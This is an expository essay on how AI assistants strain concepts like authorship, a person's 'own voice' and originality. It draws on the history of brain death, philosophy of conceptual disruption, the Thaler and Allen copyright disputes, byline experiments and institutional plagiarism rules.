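# Concepts that AI assistants already strain in ordinary requests

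## What it means for a concept to be strained

People now bring an AI assistant requests like "Write a eulogy for my father in his own voice, from these recordings." An AI assistant is a product that answers requests using a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more of it. It can return a usable draft in a minute or so. People have always helped one another with eulogies, but several words in this request took their meaning from a time when only a person could carry it out, and they apply less clearly to what an assistant produces.

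The concept of "his own voice" is strained here. Until recently, a sentence in a man's own voice was one that he had composed, in his own manner, and meant. The draft is in the father's manner, but he neither composed it nor meant it. (If the daughter also runs the text through a speech program, it will sound like him as well.) "Write" is strained too, because the father supplied the turns of phrase, the daughter the idea and the assistant the sentences, but the funeral programme has room for only one name. The father's permission is also unclear. He was happy to talk into a phone about his allotment for the grandchildren, but that doesn't show whether he agreed to this.

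An agent is an assistant that also acts through tools, accounts or devices, for instance by emailing the finished eulogy to the undertaker. An ordinary request is one that an assistant receives in everyday use, not a thought experiment or a test case. The eulogy is an invented example of such a request.

### A test for strain

A criterion is a feature by which people normally decide whether a word applies, as composing the words is for "author". A concept is strained when its criteria used to occur together and now come apart, so that competent speakers who agree on the facts disagree or hesitate over whether it applies. In a particular case there are four things to check:

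- The speakers agree on the facts.
- They still disagree, or hesitate, over the word.
- They do so because criteria that used to occur together have come apart.
- Something practical depends on the answer.

A concept is strained when criteria that used to agree give different answers in a case that people have to decide. Suppose the daughter and her brother both know exactly how the draft was written. She wants the programme to say "in his own words". He thinks that would be false, yet he cannot name a fact that she has missed. He judges by who put the sentences together, while she judges by whose phrases and opinions they are. In their father's lifetime those two criteria hardly ever gave different answers. Now they do, and the siblings have to settle the wording before the programme goes to the printer on Thursday.

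Many requests are hard for reasons other than a strained concept, and the same eulogy can supply an example of each. If the daughter adds "keep it short", she has used a vague word. No exact line separates short from long, and any sensible length will do. "Voice" is ambiguous because it can mean a way of phrasing things or the sound of someone speaking, but both meanings are settled and she knows which one she had in mind. The assistant may lack information that she has, such as whether her father's first wife will be in the front row. It may also be that nobody knows whether the man laughing on the ninth recording is the father or his late brother, and thinking about the word "father" won't settle it. Finally, she may want the speech to be truthful about his drinking and gentle with her mother. This is a conflict of values, or value tension, because she understands both "truthful" and "gentle"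 but cannot have both in full.

In practice, these difficulties have different remedies. Vagueness calls for a reasonable choice, ambiguity and missing information for a question, factual uncertainty for evidence, and a conflict of values for a trade-off. The brother and sister can't use any of these to settle whether the words are their father's. Somebody has to decide how the phrase will apply from now on, and that decision will affect people who took no part in it.

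### The ventilator and the word "dead"

Medicine faced a case of this kind long before there were AI assistants. For most of history, a person's heart, lungs and brain failed within minutes of one another. Clinton (2025) explains in *Defining Death Anew* that the brain dies without the blood that the heart and lungs supply, and the heart and lungs stop without stimulation from the brain. A doctor who found no pulse and no breath could therefore pronounce death without asking which of these failures counted as death.

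From the 1950s on, the mechanical ventilator broke that dependence in one direction by pumping air into the lungs of patients who could not breathe unaided. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* points out that heart-lung bypass broke it in the other direction, because it kept blood circulating in surgical patients whose own hearts had stopped. Hospitals came to have patients with warm bodies, beating hearts and no sign of brain activity. As Halsband (2025) summarizes in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, these patients counted as dead by their breathing and brain activity but alive by their hearts. Clinicians and relatives were left confused.

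Whether comatose patients counted as dead had serious practical consequences. According to Clinton, doctors in the late 1960s had no consistently accepted way to take a living comatose patient off life support; the court decision that let a surrogate make that choice came only in 1976. These patients occupied scarce beds. Transplant surgeons also needed organs from bodies in which blood was still flowing, and taking the heart of a living patient would have meant killing him.

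Early in 1968 Henry Beecher, an anaesthesiologist at Harvard Medical School, persuaded the dean to set up a committee, as the ethicist Robert Truog recounts in *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (Harvard Gazette, 2018). The committee's thirteen members included a lawyer, a theologian and a historian of science. That August they published their report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher, Adams, Barger and colleagues, 1968). Its first sentence gives their purpose as "to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death".

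The report recounts an Arkansas lawsuit that meets the test for strain almost point by point. Hugh and Lucy Smith were in a car crash in April 1957. He was dead at the scene, and she lay unconscious in hospital for seventeen days. The suit depended on which of them had died first. The petitioner argued that they had died together, since both had lost the power to will at the same instant and neither had regained consciousness. In 1958 the state's supreme court dismissed the petition without hearing the medical evidence. The court took the meaning of "dead" as settled: "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead". It therefore had no need to doubt the account of the seventeen days.

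Beecher and his colleagues explained that the rule had worked well because the brain would die within minutes once breathing and heartbeat stopped, so the absence of a heartbeat was an accurate enough sign. That was no longer true once doctors could resuscitate patients and support them artificially. They replaced the old sign with tests for a permanently non-functioning brain. The patient has no reflexes, has fixed and wide pupils, and doesn't respond even to intense pain. Physicians watch for at least an hour and see no spontaneous movement or breathing. If the patient is on a respirator, they turn it off for three minutes and see no effort to breathe. Where the equipment is available, a flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, confirms the finding. The doctors must rule out low body temperature and sedating drugs, and repeat all the tests at least 24 hours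 later.

Beecher and colleagues also specified that the physician should declare death before switching off the respirator. In the other order, they warned, doctors would be switching it off on someone whom the law still counted as alive. The patient and the machine are the same in either order, and only the moment at which the word "dead" applies is different.

The committee did not explain why irreversible coma should *be* death. Truog says that equating them is not entirely intuitive, and *Brain Death* (2018), a critique in the *Hastings Center Report*, holds that the committee offered a useful concept but lacked a coherent one. Courts and legislatures mostly adopted the useful concept. In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart of a man named Bruce Tucker without his family's consent. They won the wrongful-death suit in 1972 on the ground that the state of his brain meant he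 was already dead. A model statute of 1980, now law in thirty-seven American states, counts a person as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Clinton shows that its drafters deliberately left open how these two criteria relate, so that enough people could support it. An attempt to revise the statute began in 2020 and stalled indefinitely in 2023. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* cites the case of Jahi McMath, whom doctors declared dead in California in 2013 on neurological grounds and again in New Jersey in 2018 when her circulation failed.

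So a strained concept can have a workable rule even when people disagree about what underlies it. The case also shows how strain differs from vagueness within a single word. Dying has always been gradual, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it, on one view, to the change from dawn to dusk. That vagueness troubled few people before the ventilator. The ventilated patient poses a different problem because he clearly passes one test for being alive and clearly fails another. Some philosophers treat the two problems alike and call death a fuzzy set, with some patients neither fully alive nor fully dead, but even they trace the modern debates to these in-between conditions.

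### Open texture, contest and muddle

Philosophers had described the general possibility before the ventilator made it a problem for hospitals. In *Verifiability* (1945), Friedrich Waismann imagined an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after it has plainly died. Nobody knows whether it is a cat, because nobody ever needed a rule for such cases. Waismann used the term "open texture" for this feature of words, meaning that an unforeseen case can always arise that a word's established use does not settle. He distinguished this from vagueness, which makes people apply words like "heap" and "pink" inconsistently and which a stricter rule would fix. People apply "gold" consistently, but no list of rules could prevent every future doubt about what counts as gold.

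Nearly every word for things in the world has open texture, so open texture alone does not show which words will cause trouble. "Cat" has it, for example, but is not strained. A concept is strained when many unforeseen cases have arrived and something depends on how they are classified.

W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) is about words that people have never agreed on, such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice". Each is a term of approval for an achievement with several parts. Rival camps weigh the parts differently, each camp knows that the others dispute its use, and the argument goes on indefinitely without anybody being unreasonable. Such disputes can arise without new technology, but a concept can be both contested and strained. Hopster et al. (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, observe that people have disputed what it is to be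 human throughout intellectual history, so a robot that raises the question again does not overturn a clear earlier answer. When two people disagree over whether a chatbot can be a friend, a useful check on whether the chatbot has strained the concept is to ask if they would have agreed about a pen pal.

The link to practice comes from James Moor, who argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers give people new abilities, and therefore choices for which they have no policy. He called this a policy vacuum. People who try to fill it often discover a conceptual muddle as well. His example was the protection of computer programs. Before people could decide what the law should protect, they had to decide whether a program was an idea (which nobody owns), the expression of an idea (like a book), or a process (like an industrial method). Each answer pointed to a different legal regime.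 Choosing a description therefore largely determined the policy, and for the same reason the test for strain is whether something practical depends on the word.

### Conceptual disruption and its rival accounts

Philosophers of technology now call such cases conceptual disruption, which broadly means that a technology interrupts the normal working of a concept or group of concepts. Hopster defines it more narrowly, as a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise it, and distinguishes three forms. In a gap, people lack any suitable concept for the new thing. In an overlap, more than one existing concept seems to fit, and it is unclear which is best. In a misalignment, an existing concept seems to fit well enough, but using it that way works against values that its users would endorse on reflection.

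Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, illustrate all three. Brain death is their gap. Their overlap is love between people and robots: if love is a matter of loving behaviour, a robot could qualify, and if it takes real emotions and intentions, present robots do not. Their misalignment is the word "agency" as people apply it to language models, which critics fear will move responsibility from the companies that build the models to the models themselves. (The product sense of "agent" given earlier carries no such implication.)

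Conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts, usually aims at improvement. A philosopher might propose a better concept of misogyny, for example. Hopster and Löhr's main point is that after a technological disruption the aim is more often adaptation, which means keeping a stock of concepts in working order. Nobody needed the concept of brain death before there were ventilators. Introducing it reduced the confusion that ventilators had caused, but did not obviously improve on the concepts people had before that confusion. On this view, someone who proposes a new rule for "author" does not have to show that the old rule was defective, only that the new one lets people go on giving credit and taking blame. A response to disruption can also be conservative, as when ethicists defend the existing idea of love against a looser one.

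Has the concept changed in such cases, or only people's interpretation of it? The usual way to draw the distinction comes from John Rawls, who held that people with rival accounts of justice share one *concept* of justice but have different *conceptions*, or more specific interpretations, of it. Beecher made a related distinction about death, leaving the definition to philosophers and theologians and treating the criteria as a technical matter. The article *Cerebral death* likewise argues that a criterion based on the cerebrum doesn't change the old concept of death, which it takes to be the loss of personhood. Others would reply that someone who calls a body with a heartbeat dead no longer means by "dead" what the Arkansas judges meant.

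Löhr's *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023) suggests that philosophers of technology don't need to answer the question in its title. On his account, changes in the inferences that lead from one concept to another disrupt social life, whether or not any single concept has changed. Calling someone "dead" used to imply that treatment may stop, burial may follow and the body will go cold. With a ventilated patient, some of these inferences held and others failed. "He wrote it" works in a similar way, since listeners infer that he chose the words, believes them and will answer for them. We can list which of these inferences still hold for the eulogy without first settling what the concept of writing is, and for practical purposes that list may be enough.

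Philosophers also disagree about how uncertainty relates to disruption. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the book that contains Hopster's, Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues give profound uncertainty about how to classify things as an example of how technologies disrupt concepts. Other philosophers in the field object that uncertainty is neither necessary nor sufficient for disruption. When astronomers began to look for planets around other stars, the definition of a planet required an orbit around the sun. Everyone could see that the new objects fell outside it and that astronomy needed another word, "exoplanet", so the vocabulary had failed without making anyone unsure how to classify anything. Conversely, in 2011 physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to outrun light, and for a while did not know whether "faster than light" applied to them. The cause was a badly attached cable,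 and the concept itself was not disrupted. These philosophers prefer to define disruption as an interruption in normal functioning, which may or may not bring uncertainty with it.

They also insist that disruption occurs at different levels. It may affect a single concept, a cluster of connected ones, as the ventilator affected "alive" and "dead" together, or the whole conceptual scheme, when no existing word classifies the new thing as precisely as people need, as happened to the astronomers. These levels are connected because trouble in one concept tends to spread to its neighbours. Under the threefold scheme, the same case can look like a gap to one philosopher and an overlap to another. Attention to timing also helps here, because the ventilator plausibly produced both in turn. The overlap came first, when the same patient counted as both alive and dead by the old criteria. Once doctors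 judged death by the brain, they still lacked a name for a dead patient with a pulse, and the term "brain death" filled that gap.

The test for strain is narrower than any of these accounts. It picks out only cases in which a person who uses a word carefully, and has all the facts, cannot settle whether the word applies. It leaves out the exoplanets, because nobody hesitated, and the neutrinos, because the facts were in doubt. It can also miss misalignment. If people start calling a companion app a friend without hesitating, the test does not count this as strain, even if the habit harms them.

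### When the user's wish runs out

Those cases are awkward for an assistant whose job is to do what its user wants. With most unclear requests, the user already has the answer and the assistant only has to find it out. The daughter knows whether she meant her father's phrasing or how he sounded. But if the assistant asks whether "his own voice" allows sentences he never said, she may find that she has no view, since nothing she wanted before had depended on one. Her wish leaves that question open because the concept she used to form it does.

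She can make up her mind on the spot, but then she is deciding something she had seemed to be reporting, and her decision may well vary with how the assistant words the question. If the assistant picks a reading without asking, which researchers call ambiguity collapse, it has made the decision for her. The decision is also not hers alone. Lucy Smith's relatives could not decide for themselves whether she had died in the car, because a court had to use the word too. The brother has a say in what counts as his father's words, and the mourners who will hear them have a weaker one.

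An assistant can often fulfil a request that contains a strained word, because the user cares about the features and hardly at all about the label. If the daughter says she wants something that sounds like Dad and makes her mother laugh, the assistant can write it. Nobody has to decide whether the words are "his" until the piece needs a byline.

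## Who counts as the author of assisted work

A funeral programme has room for one author's name because, until recently, one person usually did everything that the name stood for. Someone who writes a letter by herself supplies the ideas, composes the words, and controls how the ideas are expressed. She is also responsible for anything false in the letter and holds the rights to it. The word "author" covered all five criteria, and for most writing nobody had a reason to say which of them mattered.

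Composing the words and controlling the expression are easy to confuse. Composing means producing the sentences. Controlling the expression means deciding which sentences the finished piece will contain, and a person can do that even when someone else writes them. A novelist whose secretary roughs out a chapter controls its expression if she corrects every line, but not if she accepts it unread.

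An assistant can take over some of these jobs and leave the rest with the user. How many it takes over depends on the request:

| Request | Who composes the words | Who supplies the ideas | Who controls the expression | Who answers for the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct my grammar | The user | The user | The user | The user |
| Turn my notes into a report | The assistant | The user | The user, as far as she revises the draft | The user |
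| Write a wedding speech from three facts | The assistant | Mostly the assistant | The speaker, as far as he revises the draft | The speaker |
| Write a novel from one line | The assistant | Almost entirely the assistant | Hardly anyone, unless the user rewrites it | Whoever publishes it |

A user whose grammar the assistant corrects is still the author by every criterion. If the assistant also rewrites half her sentences, her case becomes more like that of the report, but this is ordinary vagueness. The employee who requests the report meets some of the criteria but not others. She knows what she saw on the site visit and the assistant doesn't, but she wrote none of the sentences that her manager will read. The best man supplied three facts for his speech and none of the jokes or sentiment, but he will deliver it in front of the bride's parents. The user who asked for a novel contributed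 only a premise.

The table leaves out who holds the rights because that depends on which of the other criteria a legal system applies. Officials in two countries have now had to choose which criteria to apply to the same picture.

### A picture without an author in the United States

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied in the United States to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026) describes the picture as showing train tracks running into a tunnel framed by green and purple plants. Thaler says that the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he built, made it without help. His application named the system as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human being had created the work, and Thaler sued.

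The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so the judges inferred the meaning from the Act's other provisions. Millett (2025), writing for the court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, noted that under the Act an author owns property from the moment the work exists. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and a widow, widower or children can inherit certain rights. An author has a nationality or a domicile, signs documents to transfer ownership and, in a joint work, intends the contributions to merge. None of this applies to a machine, and the Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them.

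Millett thought the provisions, taken together, made sense only if authors were human, but she did not treat any one of these features as necessary for authorship. Authors need not have children, and married women in the nineteenth century counted as authors even though they could not legally own their copyrights.

The court therefore required the author to be a human being, a criterion that comes before all five in the table and the list above. It drew this requirement largely from the rules about holding rights, and did not need to ask who had composed the picture or controlled its details. Thaler objected that companies can be authors, since the Act treats an employer as the author of what employees make. Millett replied that the Act says the employer is "considered" the author. A human being must first create the work, and authorship passes to the employer at once.

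Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The court did not decide this because he had not raised it before the Copyright Office. Millett added that the rule does not exclude work made with AI, as long as the author is the person who created, operated or used the system. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The picture has no copyright in the United States because the only author Thaler named to the Copyright Office was a machine.

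### The same picture in India

India's Copyright Office ruled on the picture on 31 August 2026. Unlike the American statute, India's defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler had again named his system as the author, this time calling it DABUS.

The Office found that the picture was original. According to The Indian Express, it reasoned that nothing on record showed copying from an existing work and that the image was creative enough to pass a low threshold. It then asked who had caused the work. DABUS had carried out the process, but Thaler had designed the system, decided how it would function and set it going. The Indian Express quotes the registrar, Unnat Pandit, as writing that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work". Because a machine without legal personality could not be an author, the Office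 concluded that Thaler had caused the picture.

The Office let him amend the application to name himself, which would have secured the registration. He declined, arguing that the register should record how the picture was made, and the Office refused the application. It also rejected his fallback request to list DABUS as the "technological generator", because that might indirectly give the system legal status.

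Both countries refused to recognize the machine as an author, but they differed over Thaler. India treated the person who caused the work to be created as its author, which requires very little of that person. Thaler said that DABUS had produced the picture with no text prompt and no human intervention while it ran. He did not compose the picture or choose what it would depict. He is the author in India's sense because the picture would not exist without him. The registrar called this responsibility, but being responsible for a work's existence is different from having to answer for its contents.

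The Indian criterion does not clearly identify one author when someone makes an everyday request. Thaler both built the system and started it. When a best man asks a commercial assistant for a speech, a company has built the system and he has started it, so each has some claim to have caused the result. A similar choice would arise under British and Irish law, which treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

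### Why prompts alone are not enough

Most people who use an assistant want to name themselves as the author. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to make her its author.

Copyright covers expression, not ideas, and the Copyright Office treated prompts as instructions that convey ideas. It accepted that a prompt may reflect a user's "mental conception", as Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025) notes, but held that the system turns that conception into particular words or shapes. As evidence, it pointed out that systems can add things the user never mentioned, omit things she did mention, and produce a different result each time from the same prompt, as Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights,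 Gov't Report Says* summarizes.

A user can still be the author of part of a work. She keeps the copyright in any of her own writing or drawing that remains perceptible in the output, and she can gain copyright in her arrangement or modification of the machine's material if it is creative enough. Authorship can be split even within a single page, as it was in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova. The US Copyright Office registered the book before discovering that Kashtanova had generated the pictures with the image generator Midjourney, using what they described as hundreds or thousands of prompts. In 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one, recognizing Kashtanova as the author of the text and of the selection and arrangement of pictures and text, but not of the pictures themselves.

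The Office's conclusion is explicitly about "current generally available technology". If authorship depends on control, the same sort of user could count as an author when using a more controllable system, without any change in the law.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen is testing the rule in court. His picture *Théâtre d'Opéra Spatial* won the fine art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times before he reached an image he liked, which he then retouched and enlarged. The Office was willing to consider registering his retouching if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. Allen wanted to register the whole picture, so he sued in federal court in Colorado.

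Allen relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde. The court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports Allen's argument that he comfortably meets this definition because his 600-odd prompts were creative decisions towards a specific mental picture. He points out that a camera does the physical work of making a photograph, yet nobody doubts that the photographer is its author. He also argues that luck doesn't disqualify him, because photographers have always kept the copyright in pictures that owe something to chance.

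The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed in January 2026, compares Allen to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives the painter general directions and rejects several attempts. The collector is not the painter, however long that takes. The Office's lawyers cite a case in which a woman told programmers what her company's software should do but wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author. They contrast it with a case about a man who gave a printing firm maps and detailed directions for combining them. He could be an author because the printer only had to carry out his directions mechanically.

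The lawyers also looked at what Midjourney does with a prompt. Someone had asked it for a happy white bunny with low ears. Of the four pictures it made, several had bunnies with high ears, one bunny was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different pitchers. The lawyers argue that if one prompt can lead to such different pictures, the person who typed it did not determine what any of them looks like. Sarony, by contrast, had posed Wilde, arranged the draperies and set the light.

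This is a good reply to the claim that Allen's prompts specified the picture, but Allen concedes that they did not specify all of it. A better argument for him is that he rejected hundreds of images until one matched what he had in mind. The Office treats this as approving someone else's work, and adds that nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last. Allen's own comparison doesn't help him much, because he conceded that picking a shell on a beach may not make it yours. Still, a photographer who takes six hundred frames and prints one also does much of her work by rejecting the others.

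Allen and the American Office agree about the 624 attempts. They disagree somewhat about how much control the software allowed, and the line between an idea and its expression was unclear long before Midjourney. But the central dispute meets the test for a strained concept. In Sarony's studio, the same person conceived the picture, controlled its details and caused it to exist, so "origin" could stand for all three. Allen relies on conception and the American Office on control. The Indian registrar cited the same 1884 case to support his reading of causation.

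The ruling may settle less than either side hopes. The Office's lawyers note that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, some of which let a user edit an image step by step in plain English. Assistants that draft text already work roughly this way. The best man can tell one to drop the second joke and keep everything else, and he can continue until he has considered every sentence and chosen to keep it. Working this way looks much less like commissioning a painter. Myers (2026) reported that the suit was still pending on 25 November 2026, after both sides had asked the judge to decide it without a trial.

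The Office's approach gives fairly clear results for the four requests. The user who had her grammar corrected loses no rights. The employee has rights in any of her own wording that survives from the notes, and in revisions that are creative enough. The best man has rights only in what he rewrites, though others are unlikely to copy the rest. The user who requested the novel could lose money, because she contributed an idea and so may be unable to stop a stranger from reprinting the book. In India, she could at least argue that she caused the book to be created.

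### What people put in the byline

Copyright determines who can stop others from copying a work, but people choose a byline for other reasons. In two early experiments, people did not always choose the name they privately thought correct. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports the first, run in July 2022 with GPT-3, a language model that preceded today's assistants.

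Thirty people each produced four postcards to a friend, as if they were visiting New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of a text from an AI model for another, chose among three of the model's texts for a third, and were given a single text for the last. They posted all four on a blog-style website, where they could type whatever they liked in the author field. They also marked on a scale, from "me" to "AI", to whom each text should belong. The researchers told each person that the model had been trained on samples of their own writing, but half of them got the standard model.

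People did not regard themselves as the owners of postcards that the model had written, but they tended not to name the AI as the author either. The more influence they had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs. Training the model on their style brought the text measurably closer to their own writing, but it did not change this pattern or make them feel more like the author.

The second experiment, with 96 people, compared the AI with a supposedly human ghostwriter. Participants were more likely to say the text belonged to the ghostwriter when they believed the ghostwriter was human, so the gap between whose text they thought it was and whose name they put on it was wider in that case. They gave similar justifications in both cases.

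These are small studies of a task with almost nothing at stake. Nobody had taken the trip to New York, no friend was going to receive the card, and the researchers chose a public website partly to reduce the pressure that a real recipient might create. The scale also measures whom participants think a text should belong to, which mixes the feeling of having written it with a view about rights. Still, the experiments show that people can deny being the author in one answer and claim the byline in the next, apparently without feeling that they have lied.

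### The name of someone who can answer

Scientific journals had to define more precisely what a byline means, because readers act on what journals print. Draxler and colleagues summarize the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), under which an author must have contributed significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the version for publication, and taken responsibility for all aspects of the work.

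The rule lets someone who critically revised a paper count as an author without having written the text, but every author must take responsibility for the work. A researcher who has an assistant turn her notes into a paper can therefore be its author if she revises the draft properly and takes responsibility for it. The assistant cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a wrong dose or an invented patient. After a few papers listed AI systems as authors, *Nature* and others adopted policies that discourage or prohibit the practice, and recommended describing the tools in the methods section.

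Responsibility for the text is probably the most useful criterion for ordinary requests, because readers mostly want a name so that they know who answers for the work. A manager who finds a wrong figure in a report needs to know whom to ask. The employee who submits the report must therefore read it, which is easy to skip, because she can't answer for what she hasn't read. The criterion doesn't suit every purpose, though. A teacher who sets an essay wants to know what the student can compose, and a student's promise to take responsibility for the assistant's sentences wouldn't show that.

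### Ghostwriting

Someone could fairly object that none of this is new. Politicians have long read out speeches they did not write, and celebrities have put their names to memoirs by other people. Medical companies also used ghostwriters, and such practices led journals to draw up authorship criteria. The second ghostwriter experiment supports the objection, because people who took credit defended themselves in much the same way whether they thought the writer was a person or a machine.

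The objection is right about credit, where any strain on the word "author" predates AI assistants. A best man whose sister wrote his speech is in nearly the same position as one who used an assistant. Both deliver words that someone or something else put together, both have guests who assume they came up with the words themselves, and both have to decide whether to mention the help.

The comparison with ghostwriting is much less convincing about rights and responsibility. Ghostwriting moved an author's jobs from one person to another, but each job was still done by someone who could be named, paid or sued. When an American court told a client that she had only supplied ideas, it implied that the programmer or painter was the author, who could then transfer the rights to her by contract. Under the same rule, a user who gives an assistant one line and gets back a novel is not its author, and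 nobody else is either. A sister who writes a speech for someone can also refuse to include a story she knows is untrue, and can say afterwards where she heard the stories she used.

Hiring a ghostwriter was a deliberate and usually expensive decision, so people knew when they had done it. A user who asks an AI assistant for better grammar on Monday and a smoother second paragraph on Tuesday may have a largely rewritten report by Friday, without ever having decided to let the assistant write it.

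## What counts as original and as one's own work

A teacher who received that report as coursework would want to know whether it was the student's own work. A plagiarism checker might find nothing copied in it, but the teacher still wouldn't know.

People call writing original in at least four senses. They may mean that its maker didn't copy it, that its maker worked it out without having seen it before, that it is new to the world, or that it shows its maker's own effort or choice. An anthology can be original in the last sense even though other people wrote every poem in it.

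Suppose a sixteen-year-old has to explain why Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. She thinks about it for an evening and writes that famine in Ireland gave the prime minister an excuse to do something he already wanted to do. Historians have argued this for generations, but the idea is new to her and she worked it out without copying anyone, which is as much as most teachers hope for.

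Her classmate pastes the question into an assistant and gets a paragraph that makes the same argument in better prose. Quite possibly none of its sentences appears in any book. The argument is new to him, but he didn't work it out, and his only effort was typing one line. Asking whether the argument is new to the assistant doesn't help much, since the model's training text almost certainly contained it. The two paragraphs are alike in copying and in newness to the world, which anyone can check by comparing them with other texts, but they differ in the two senses that depend on how the student produced the text.

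Even whether a text counts as copied depends on how copying is measured. Researchers usually count how many short runs of words in a model's output do not occur in its training text. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares meanings instead. A close paraphrase of one historian's paragraph could count as new by the usual measure but not by this one.

### Plagiarism without a source

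Copying a page from a historian used to mean that the page had a source, the historian lost credit for it, and the student both falsely claimed it as their own and avoided the work. The classmate's paragraph has only some of these features.

Whether using AI-generated text counts as plagiarism depends partly on how an institution words its definition. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) defines plagiarism as using "someone else's intellectual product", which seems to require that the product be a person's. St Peter's College, Oxford's *Plagiarism and the use of AI* (2025) gives undergraduates the university's broader definition, which covers work or ideas "from another source". The *Academic Integrity Policy* at Stanislaus State in California covers the work of another person "or from a generative AI model".

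According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), plagiarism usually harms both the author, who loses the credit, and the readers, whom it deceives about the source. If the paragraph draws a little on each of thousands of texts, a wronged author is harder to find, because no single author has lost anything noticeable. But plagiarism doesn't require a wronged author, since Oxford's definition applies with or without the author's consent. A student who hands in an essay that a friend gladly wrote for her has plagiarized.

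The assistant's text may also come from a single source that the student cannot see. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The amount recovered varied by model and by book, but it included a near-perfect copy of a Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long passages of copyrighted books from four models in commercial use.

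Models can reproduce ideas as well as wording. Earlier studies had asked experts how novel research documents written by language models were. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled such documents. The experts found that a considerable fraction were plagiarized from existing work, which automated detectors had missed. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) calls the general problem "automated plagiarism", because the misattribution arises without anyone intending it. A user can't reliably tell whether a passage combines many sources or paraphrases one, so the classmate could plagiarize a historian he has never heard of.

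If he says where the paragraph came from, he no longer claims false credit, but he has still avoided the effort. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the UK's main exam boards, gives an example. A history student's coursework is worth 22 to 24 marks, but the student relied solely on an AI tool to compare three historical sources, and acknowledged it properly. The assessor awards 20 because the student hasn't shown the skill of comparing sources.

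Bauckham (2026), in *Letter to Exam Board CEOs*, separates the two remaining criteria in the same way. As head of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, he told the boards that students who use AI in coursework lose the learning that coursework is meant to provide. If they also hide their AI use, he wrote, their marks no longer fully reflect their own work.

Institutions disagree about whether to call AI misuse plagiarism. JCQ says it can be a form of plagiarism. The University of Oxford's *AI use in summative assessment* says that breaking an assignment's AI rules is cheating and "may constitute plagiarism". Oxford's MPLS Division, which covers the sciences, tells thesis writers that "substantive original writing by Gen AI" falls under the definition of plagiarism. That phrase makes sense only if "original" means newly composed by the system, and plagiarism means submitting text that the student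 did not compose.

### An outline, feedback, a rewrite and an essay

The first student might also turn to an assistant and ask for much less than a finished paragraph. The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a school diploma in many countries, covers a range of such requests in *Evaluating 13 scenarios of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in student coursework* (2024). For university work, Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning offers departments an editable template in *Developing categories for AI use in summative assessment and communicating with students* (2026). The University of Sydney allows AI in unsupervised assessments but bars it from supervised ones unless the course coordinator permits it, according to its *Academic integrity* page (updated February 2026).

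| Request | IB assessment | Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning, "selective" use | University of Sydney, unsupervised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outline | Generally acceptable with acknowledgement | On the list of permitted uses | No breach with acknowledgement |
| Feedback on a draft | Not acceptable | Not on the list, apart from language corrections | No breach with acknowledgement |
| A rewrite | Generally not acceptable; the teacher marks the original | Spelling, grammar and punctuation only | No breach with acknowledgement |
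| A finished essay | No credit for understanding or analysis, even with a citation | Not on the list | No breach with acknowledgement |

Sydney's column concerns misconduct, so an acknowledged essay might still get a poor mark. But the same request can be routine at one institution and an offence at another.

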